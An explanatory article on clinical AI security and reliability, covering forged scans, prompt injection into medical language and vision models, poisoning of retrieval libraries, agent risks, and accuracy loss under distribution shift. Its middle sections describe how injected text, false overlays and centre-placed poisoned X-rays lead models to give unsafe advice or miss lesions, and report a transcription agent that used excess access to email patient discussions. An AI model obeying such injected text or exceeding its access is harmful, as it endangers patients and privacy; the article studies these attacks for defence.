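Testing has become cheap. Eniolade gave three AI agents a trained clinical model, patient data and a written audit plan, and had them write the code for four tests, including a fast gradient attack and a label-only attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs for $12, and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 for $8. GPT-4o completed 61% of its runs for $27. The audited models worked on tables of measurements rather than images, and an agent that follows a fixed plan finds only the weaknesses the plan covers. Despite these limits, cost is a poor reason for a manufacturer to skip testing against basic attacks.

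### Forged scans

An attacker can alter a scan to show a false lesion or hide a real one. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues demonstrated this in *CT-GAN* (2019) by training a generative network to add and remove lung cancers in CT scans. The forged scans misled three radiologists and a cancer-detection model. The team also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital network during a penetration test (a simulated break-in).

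An adversarial example does not visibly change the anatomy in a scan, so a radiologist who reads it still sees the right finding, and the disagreement with the software is a warning. A forged scan misleads both the radiologist and the software, so there is no disagreement to warn of the manipulation.

A forger also needs to know less about the model than an attacker who uses adversarial examples. Both must be able to change the image before someone reads it, either on its way from the scanner or in the archive. The adversarial attacker also needs the model's weights, a good imitation of the model, or many queries to it. The forger needs none of these, since a convincing fake tumour should work on any competent model. Adversarial training wouldn't prevent forgery, because the model is reading the forged image correctly. If the scanner digitally signed each image, the signature would expose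 either kind of later change, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest provider who controls the scanner.

Hospital systems are often easier to access than they should be. Ward workstations stay logged in for a whole shift because a delay could harm a patient, according to Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven (interviewed in Zorz, 2026, *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*). Images from outside practices may also arrive on unprotected discs, so an attacker could alter them before they reach the hospital (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*).

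### Why a language model obeys text in a record

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, defines prompt injection as input that the model "interprets as instructions rather than data". Direct injection places the instruction in the user's own message, while indirect injection places it in material that the model processes for the user, such as a referral letter.

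A language model receives the developer's instructions, the clinician's question and the referral letter as one sequence of tokens. Markers label the parts, and developers train the model to give some parts priority. But that priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the letter from affecting the output as a sentence from the clinician would. Ordinary software, by contrast, can keep commands and data apart. For example, when a hospital program looks up a patient by name, a well-written database query treats the name as a name, whatever characters it contains.

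Developers can't solve this by training the model to ignore the letter, because the letter is supposed to affect the answer. A cardiologist's letter may legitimately instruct the family doctor to stop one drug and repeat a blood test in two weeks. To distinguish this from a malicious instruction, the model would have to determine who wrote it and whether it makes medical sense.

Words on a scan can also work like words in a prompt, because vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, learn to read writing in pictures. The model divides a picture into patches and converts each into numbers that join the same sequence as the words in the prompt. It may be able to read faint or tiny lettering that a busy clinician would overlook.

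### Experiments on medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios, ranging from an unsuitable herbal product for diabetes to thalidomide in pregnancy, and ran each three times per model with a prompt injection and three times without. The injections either adapted to the patient's situation or supplied invented research and guidelines.

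The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without one. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time they were attacked, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 attacks. Two turns later, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations still contained the unsafe recommendation.

The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, five times each, with a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times out of five. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 100%, so these trials show that the attack can work on large models but are too few to rank the models by vulnerability.

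I have a larger doubt about the attack route.

In the test on the larger models, the attacker's code ran in the user's browser and added hidden instructions to the first message before the browser sent it. Such code could also rewrite the answer on the screen without involving the model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the models' safeguards, which failed against fabricated research, than about how much danger the models add for a patient with a compromised browser.

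*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tests a different kind of attacker, a company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model and writes the assistant's hidden instructions. On 200 real patient notes, malicious instructions cut GPT-4o's recommendations of a COVID-19 vaccine from 88% to 6% and raised its recommendations of a dangerous drug combination from 1% to 61%. A hospital can't rule out this attack by checking the underlying model, because the malicious instructions are in separate text that users never see.

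### Experiments on scans and surgical video

Clusmann and colleagues used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. They put an instruction to report the tissue as healthy in the prompt, in the image or in the image before it, and counted how often each model missed the lesion. They report 594 attacks in total.

| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed under attack |
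|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The paper reports attack success rates of 33% to 67%, which are roughly the differences between the two columns. Attack success usually means the share of attempts that produce the answer the attacker wanted, and by that definition the rates would be close to those in the last column. The paper's measure is stricter because it subtracts the lesions the model would have missed without the attack.

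The attack worked about as well on GPT-4o and Reka Core when the text was hidden in low-contrast or tiny lettering as when it was large and clear. Low contrast made the attack much less effective on the two Claude models, possibly because they couldn't read the words.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on video rather than still images. Four models were shown 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies and asked questions such as whether a needle was still inside the patient. The attacks put a false statement in the prompt or a false status display in the corner of the video. Each model saw each clip three times under each of six conditions, giving 1,800 answers per model.

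| Model | Accuracy without attack | False text in prompt | Display in first frame only | Display throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Most of these attacks contain no instruction, only a display that looks like the output of another detection system. A human assistant might reasonably give such a readout some weight too, but the models trusted the caption even when it contradicted a plainly visible needle. In a smaller test on bleeding, false readouts caused errors both when there was bleeding and when there was none. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.03 when the display falsely indicated bleeding.

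The team also asked the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding whether there was bleeding. Under attack, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The intermediate assessments were also wrong, so a clinician reading the model's reasoning would have found a consistent but false account.

### Whether newer models do better

The clearest improvement is between the two Gemini models. With the false display throughout, accuracy fell by 0.52 for the older model and 0.30 for the newer one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes warned that the overlay didn't match the video, but it was still right only half the time, so a surgeon couldn't have relied on it.

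Newer models are not always more robust. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 was easier to manipulate than the older Llama-2 models. A model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones better. PMC-Llama, the only medical model in the study that resisted the malicious prompts, did so largely because it understood instructions poorly.

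The newest models in these medical experiments date from 2025, so the results don't cover newer models that a hospital could buy at the end of 2026. A more recent test outside medicine gives little reason to assume the problem has gone away. *When the Spec Sheet Lies (2026)* reports that 1,953 of 3,000 injections (65.1%) through industrial documents succeeded. The most successful attacks falsified the content, which is also the main worry in a clinical letter, and worked 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task.

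### Poisoned reference documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up documents and bases its answers on them. When the system works with images, an encoder converts the patient's scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar scans have embeddings that are close together. The system finds the scans in its library with the nearest embeddings and passes them, with their reports, to the model along with the question. An attacker who can add a scan and report to the library may influence answers about patients the attacker knows nothing about.

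An attacker may find the library easier to reach than the model. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a library that takes in new material through routine updates, some of it from users. They added image-report pairs whose text contradicted the image, which reduced the F1 score (explained below) of the models' answers by up to 27.66%.

Yang and colleagues made the attack harder to spot. Many chest X-rays look alike, so their embeddings form dense groups. The team sorted sample images into 40 groups and altered one image per group, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, until its embedding lay close to the group's centre. Each altered image came up in searches for many different patients. The team also rewrote its report with changes a doctor might accept, such as a lower severity or a similar-looking disease, because models often corrected cruder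 errors using what they had learned in training.

The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the library. In one chest X-ray collection, a poisoned entry was the top search result for 33% of queries and among the top five for 76%. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions about a second collection, adjusted so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | No library | Clean library | Poisoned library | Questions where a poisoned entry came up |
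|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 69.6 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.0 | 52.7 | 39.2 | 21.0 |

The clean scores are averages over different search components, and the last column covers only some of the questions, so small differences mean little. But all four models did worse when the search returned a poisoned entry than they had with no library. The average loss over all models and tasks was smaller, at 8.78%, which a hospital might mistake for ordinary variation.

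Yang and colleagues also asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the poisoned reports among 200 texts. The researchers scored their performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV (here, the share of flagged texts that were poisoned). A perfect score is 1. The average F1 was 0.49 when 20 texts (10%) were poisoned and 0.09 when two (1%) were.

The drop could have occurred even if the annotators' skill stayed the same as poisoned texts became rare. For example, they may always have caught 60% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. These two rates are assumptions chosen to fit the drop.

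| Poisoned texts among 200 | Reported F1 | F1 at 60% sensitivity and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With two poisoned texts, such an annotator would flag about 21 texts, of which about one would be poisoned. A sepsis score has a low PPV on wards where sepsis is rare for the same reason. Two annotators are too few for a firm estimate, and they read the texts without a patient in front of them. But manual review of a large library looks impractical even for readers with some skill, because most of their work would go into false alarms.

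Automatic filters did little better. Yang and colleagues tried seven. The most effective removed entries whose image and text didn't match, which cut the share of queries with a poisoned entry in the top five from 76% to 58%. The other six left it at 70% or more. Most of the filters look for outliers, but this attack places its images at the centre of a group, where they look typical.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

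Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared defences on 13 open models, placing malicious instructions either in the user's question or in a retrieved document. Another language model judged whether each answer could cause severe harm. Without defences, the share of answers judged capable of causing severe harm ranged across models from 64% to 99% when the instructions were in the question, and from 2% to 64% when they were in a document. The second range applies only once the system has retrieved the document, so the risk in practice also depends on how often that happens.

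These rates are probably too high. The judge model failed to return a usable verdict for about 27% of the answers, and the benchmark counts each of those answers as severe harm. Comparisons between defences are also rough, because the percentages are based on only 67 direct and 64 indirect cases per model.

The "input guard" below is a small model that rewrites the user's question to remove suspicious commands. "Stricter instructions" tell the main model to rank its developer's instructions above retrieved text. The combined defence cleans both the question and the documents.

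| | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | Meditron-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, severe harm: no defence | 65.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Direct injection, severe harm: input guard | 50.7% | 68.7% | 89.6% |
| Document injection, severe harm: no defence | 7.8% | 37.5% | 53.1% |
| Document injection, severe harm: stricter instructions | 1.6% | 39.1% | 48.4% |
| Document injection, severe harm: combined defence | 4.7% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
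| Harmless questions refused: no defence | 3.1% | 7.1% | 16.0% |
| Harmless questions refused: combined defence | 3.8% | 5.4% | 33.6% |

Qwen's improvement from 7.8% to 1.6% is a change from five cases to one. The combined defence made Meditron, a model tuned for medicine, refuse a third of harmless questions, twice as many as before. Meditron still gave severely harmful answers in more than a third of the document attacks. Clinicians would probably stop using such a tool, or look for ways round its safeguards.

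How well other defences work also depends heavily on the model. Clusmann and colleagues added an instruction to behave ethically, which cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. A second copy of the model, acting as a supervisor, did not stop the attacks either. The supervisor looks at the same manipulated image and has the same weakness.

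Paraphrasing a prompt before it reaches the model can break an attack that relies on particular wording. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, paraphrasing lowered the success rate of malicious prompts by 33 percentage points on GPT-4o but only 6 on Llama-3.3. GPT-4o did the paraphrasing in both cases, which may explain part of the difference. Paraphrasing also adds a model call to every request and could drop a dose or a negation from the prompt.

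A developer can also keep free text out of the model's input altogether. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support (2026)* describes an intensive-care tool in which a language model writes short summaries from vital signs, laboratory values, risk scores and a medication list, all supplied as numbers or terms from a fixed vocabulary. The model doesn't receive the free-text notes, so a malicious sentence in a note can't reach it. False numbers still can, and the summary omits anything recorded only in the notes. That omission is acceptable in a tool that explains a risk score, but a tool that summarises referral letters has to read their text.

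### Agents that can write to the record

An agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a task in several steps. A clinical agent might read incoming referrals, look up the patient, draft a reply and book a test. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health-care security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisations had agents in production and 44% said they were testing them. The digital security company Imprivata commissioned the survey and has an interest in the result, but even half the reported use would be substantial.

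An injected instruction makes a chatbot give bad advice, which does harm only if a clinician acts on it. An agent with permission to place orders can carry out the instruction itself. Experts quoted by Bettelheim worry about changed orders and about outsiders taking over an agent to search for patient data. These are warnings about what could happen, and the survey counted deployments rather than attacks. Zhang and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on how common prompt injection is in practice.

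An agent's output can also become its next input. If instructions injected into a letter lead an agent to write a false allergy into the record, every later model and clinician will read that allergy as part of the patient's history. Deleting the letter won't remove the allergy, so the hospital has to find everything the agent wrote after reading the letter. It can do this only if it logged which documents the agent read and which entries it made.

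Attackers also benefit from repetition. If an agent resists 99% of malicious letters and an attacker sends 100, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Referrals and patient messages cost almost nothing to send, and failed attempts may go unnoticed.

An agent can do damage without an attacker. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in which a transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old calendar invitation. It recorded discussions about seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The agent had more access than its task required, which an attacker could also exploit.

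Strict permissions are therefore a better protection than the model's own judgment. An agent that can only read can't change an order, whatever instructions a letter contains. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. A hospital can also let agents prepare orders but require a clinician to sign each one. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and it works only if the clinician checks each order before signing.

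## Accuracy lost when patients, equipment or practice change

A clinical AI system can lose accuracy without an attack or a change to its software. If a hospital's patients, laboratory or working practices differ from those in the training data, the same model gives worse answers. The system keeps running, and its scores still look normal.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be a patient's inputs and y the outcome, 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a shift as a difference in the joint distribution P(x, y), which may appear when a model moves to another site or simply stays in use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

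P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a ward may start admitting older patients, but an 85-year-old with given test results has the same risk as before. A model that had learned the correct risk for every kind of patient would be unaffected. Real models are trained on few examples of some kinds of patient, and they become less accurate when those patients become common.

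A change in how common the condition is, or prevalence shift, means that P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Sick patients look as sick patients always did, but there are more or fewer of them. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not move, but PPV does, as in the earlier sepsis example. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

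If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 20% of patients have the condition, its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If only 2% have it, PPV falls to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. A tool that a specialist clinic found reliable can therefore produce mostly false alarms in general practice, where the condition is rarer.

The change in prevalence also makes predicted risks wrong, but if nothing else has changed, they are easy to correct without retraining the model. The developer multiplies each patient's odds by the new prevalence odds divided by the old ones. A flagged patient in the clinic has odds of 2.25 (a 69% risk). Multiplying by 0.0204/0.25 gives odds of 0.18, which is again a 16% risk.

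The third kind is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x), often called concept shift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccination to predict death from COVID-19. Once most people were vaccinated, patients with the same inputs had a much lower risk of death, which the model would dangerously overestimate.

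Actual events rarely fit only one definition. A new laboratory kit that reads 10% higher changes the inputs, but it also changes what a given number means, so P(y | x) changes too. The pandemic brought many changes at once. At 24 US hospitals, the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left fewer patients in hospital, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions a widely used sepsis alert system that staff had to switch off during the pandemic because it did not work properly after the patient population changed.

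### The Epic Sepsis Model outside its maker's data

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis (67%), so 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

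Epic disputed the findings. It said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, that a hospital has to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that associated its system with 4% lower mortality from sepsis (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*).

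The threshold argument is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63. The 183 patients are a better argument, since early warnings are meant for patients like them, but 6,971 alerts works out to about 38 for each of these patients. Lower mortality would not show that the model ranks patients well, because a hospital that installs a sepsis alert usually pays more attention to sepsis in other ways too.

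In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides define sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range therefore comes from the definition of sepsis rather than from Michigan's patients.

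A later Michigan study found that the first version of the sepsis model did no better than chance on data from before any treatment or medical test (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*). That version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so its predictions largely reflected what doctors already suspected.

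Accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled results from eleven sites in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got an AUROC of 0.65. Within one network of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, had the two lowest figures. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Differences in how common sepsis was can't be the only cause, because they wouldn't have changed the AUROC on their own. The patients without sepsis at those hospitals were probably already so ill that they looked septic.

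Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical study came out. The best evidence on the new version is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the two versions on the same patients at four US health systems. The new version performed better at every site and threshold. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The new version kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

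| Version 2, at the threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis stays excluded for want of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

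A hospital can't copy its threshold settings from another hospital. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer there. Sepsis is less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the model's PPV is higher at MetroHealth because its specificity is much better there. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would be about 6%.

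The last row excludes patients who became septic in the first hour before having a blood count. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. Counting these patients as misses lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%, though their doctors may well have spotted the sepsis anyway. False alarms also remain a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

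By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Shortcuts in medical images

An antibiotic order is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't the sign of disease the developer wanted the model to find. Shortcuts are harder to spot in images because an image has no list of named inputs to check.

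Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from those two sources and from Indiana. They also trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Much of the image contained clues to its source, and the strong clues included the markers that technicians place to show left and right.

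Knowing the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. A program could ignore the lungs and rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without it, the program ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this model.

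The model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on a mixture of the two and 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 overstated its accuracy, because it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It did about as well in Indiana as on either source, though people often read the lower Indiana score as a loss of accuracy at a new site. The models trained on a single source are better evidence of a real loss. The Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images, and the NIH model fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had just 39 pneumonia images, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

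These results don't prove that the combined model used the hospital as a clue, so the team tested this with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the sources. When both sources had 5% pneumonia, the model did equally well on new images from those sources and on images from Indiana. When one had 9% and the other 1%, it scored higher on new images from the same mixture but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the model learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

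The cue can be crude. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the risk of training a screening model at a large teaching hospital, where the scanner stamps a code in the corner of each image, and then using it at district clinics whose machines stamp a different code or none. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) explains that a typical shortcut in X-rays of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) is the chest drain. A patient with a drain has usually already been diagnosed and treated, so a model that relies on drains will score well on old images but miss the patients who still need one.

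A model that can identify which hospital a tissue slide came from doesn't necessarily use that information for its diagnosis, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). The review cites a test of 20 pathology models on slides from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. It also cites an experiment that removed hospital information from one such model's features. The AUROC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so that model's recognition of disease barely depended on the hospital information.

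To find out what a model uses, an evaluator can change one thing in an image and see how the output changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an image editor that adds a disease to a normal chest X-ray without changing the rest of the anatomy. In tests on four existing models, adding a single disease also raised the predictions for unrelated diseases. With Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models seem to have learned that a patient with one disease tends to have others.

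However, the editor sometimes added findings the team hadn't requested. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show some other disease, and in 92% of those edited to show fluid in the lungs. Some of the models' reactions that had been counted as wrong were therefore right. Training a model on pairs of real and edited images removed most of the effect and raised AUROC on outside data for five of six diseases. But because each edited image had only one added disease, the training also made the model tend to underrate a second disease when it had found a first.

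### Patient groups that the average hides

Mixing groups of patients can inflate a sepsis score's AUROC, as mixing hospitals did for the X-rays. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts.

| Patients | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC |
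|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Emergency department only, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted after a planned operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |

The overall AUROC of 0.89 is based on pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without. In about two-thirds of these pairs, the patient with sepsis was in a hospital bed and the other never needed one. Telling those two apart is not much help to a doctor on the ward, who has to pick out the septic patient among those admitted. For most admitted patients, the relevant AUROC is 0.75. The overall AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance.

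Race and sex made less difference than how patients entered the hospital. AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and the four-system study found no group whose results differed much from what would be expected given its sepsis rate. These results are reassuring about risk ranking, but groups with equal AUROCs can have quite different sensitivities at the same threshold, so a single alert threshold may not catch the same share of cases in every group.

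A shift can also reduce accuracy for only some groups of patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. When the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) changed at one hospital, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. When the use of D-dimer, a test for blood clots, changed, AUROC fell by 0.11 for cancer patients. In both cases, the model had learned from doctors' old ordering habits, and doctors were now ordering the test differently, though the test itself had not become less accurate.

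Models from academic hospitals worked in community hospitals, but those moved the other way lost accuracy, including for patients aged 65 or over.

### Models that alter their own data

Once a model is in use, its alerts change what happens to patients, which changes the records the hospital later uses to evaluate or retrain the model.

In the earlier table of 1,000 inpatients, the score raised 149 alerts, 56 of them for patients who went on to develop sepsis, and missed 14 others who did. Suppose that doctors act on the alerts and prevent sepsis in 28 of the 56. An evaluator who looks at the records afterwards finds 28 correct alerts out of 149, a PPV of 19% instead of 38%. Sensitivity appears to be 28 out of 42, or 67%, instead of 80%. The score is exactly as good as before, but both measures fall because doctors used its alerts to prevent sepsis.

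Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and its PPV by about 65%. A hospital that relied on those figures might drop a model that was saving lives.

Retraining on such records could be even more dangerous. The new model would learn that patients with these early signs have a 19% risk, because that was their risk *with* treatment. If 19% is below the alert threshold, the alerts stop, then the treatment stops, and the risk goes back up to 38%. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites an earlier warning that models in use can become hazardous in this way unless someone monitors them.

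Alerts can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. The usual research definition of sepsis counts a patient as infected if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. The researchers at the four health systems acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the new version was introduced. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by running the model in shadow mode, which a hospital can do only before it starts using the model.

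Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that separates the effect of the alert on treatment from the effect of treatment on the patient:

true PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the model on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowered the outcome rate by 28 in 1,000, so its effect is −0.028, and it flagged 0.149 of the patients. The result is 0.188 + 0.188, which restores the 38%. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the reduction of 28 from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors now give it. Any hidden difference between treated and untreated patients will distort the estimate. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't work for a continually updated score like Epic's. Withholding the score from randomly chosen patients would give a cleaner estimate, but it could worsen their care once staff rely on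 the model.

### Monitoring, and why outcomes arrive late

*From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Cost and the wait for outcomes are both obstacles. A hospital can't check a prediction of death within two weeks until the two weeks have passed and the records are available. A cancer that a model misses on an X-ray may be found a year later. For many imaging findings, routine care never produces an outcome to check against, so the hospital has to pay a radiologist to read the images again.

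Even when outcomes are available, there may be too few of them. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 90% and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (one-sided) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

or about 70. In practice, the hospital would investigate if the model missed 12 or more of 70 cases. Only sick patients count towards sensitivity, so if 1% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 7,000 patients. At 50 patients a day, that takes nearly five months, with the model missing twice as many cases as it should the whole time.

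The estimate of 70 cases is also optimistic because it assumes the original 90% is known exactly. If that figure comes from a sample as well, the hospital needs about 157 cases from before and 157 from after. It also needs to find the cases the model missed, which means checking patients without an alert. If it follows up only flagged patients, it will find no missed cases, and its measured sensitivity will be 100% regardless of the true figure. A hospital that repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent.

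Tracking accuracy separately for each patient group can reveal a decline much sooner than tracking the overall figure. Suppose a group accounts for a tenth of the sick patients, and sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to 60%. Overall sensitivity drops only to 87%, which takes about 670 cases to detect. Within the group, 13 cases are enough, and a hospital would see that many among about 130 cases overall. The drawback is that a hospital tracking twenty groups runs twenty tests, which produces more false alarms.

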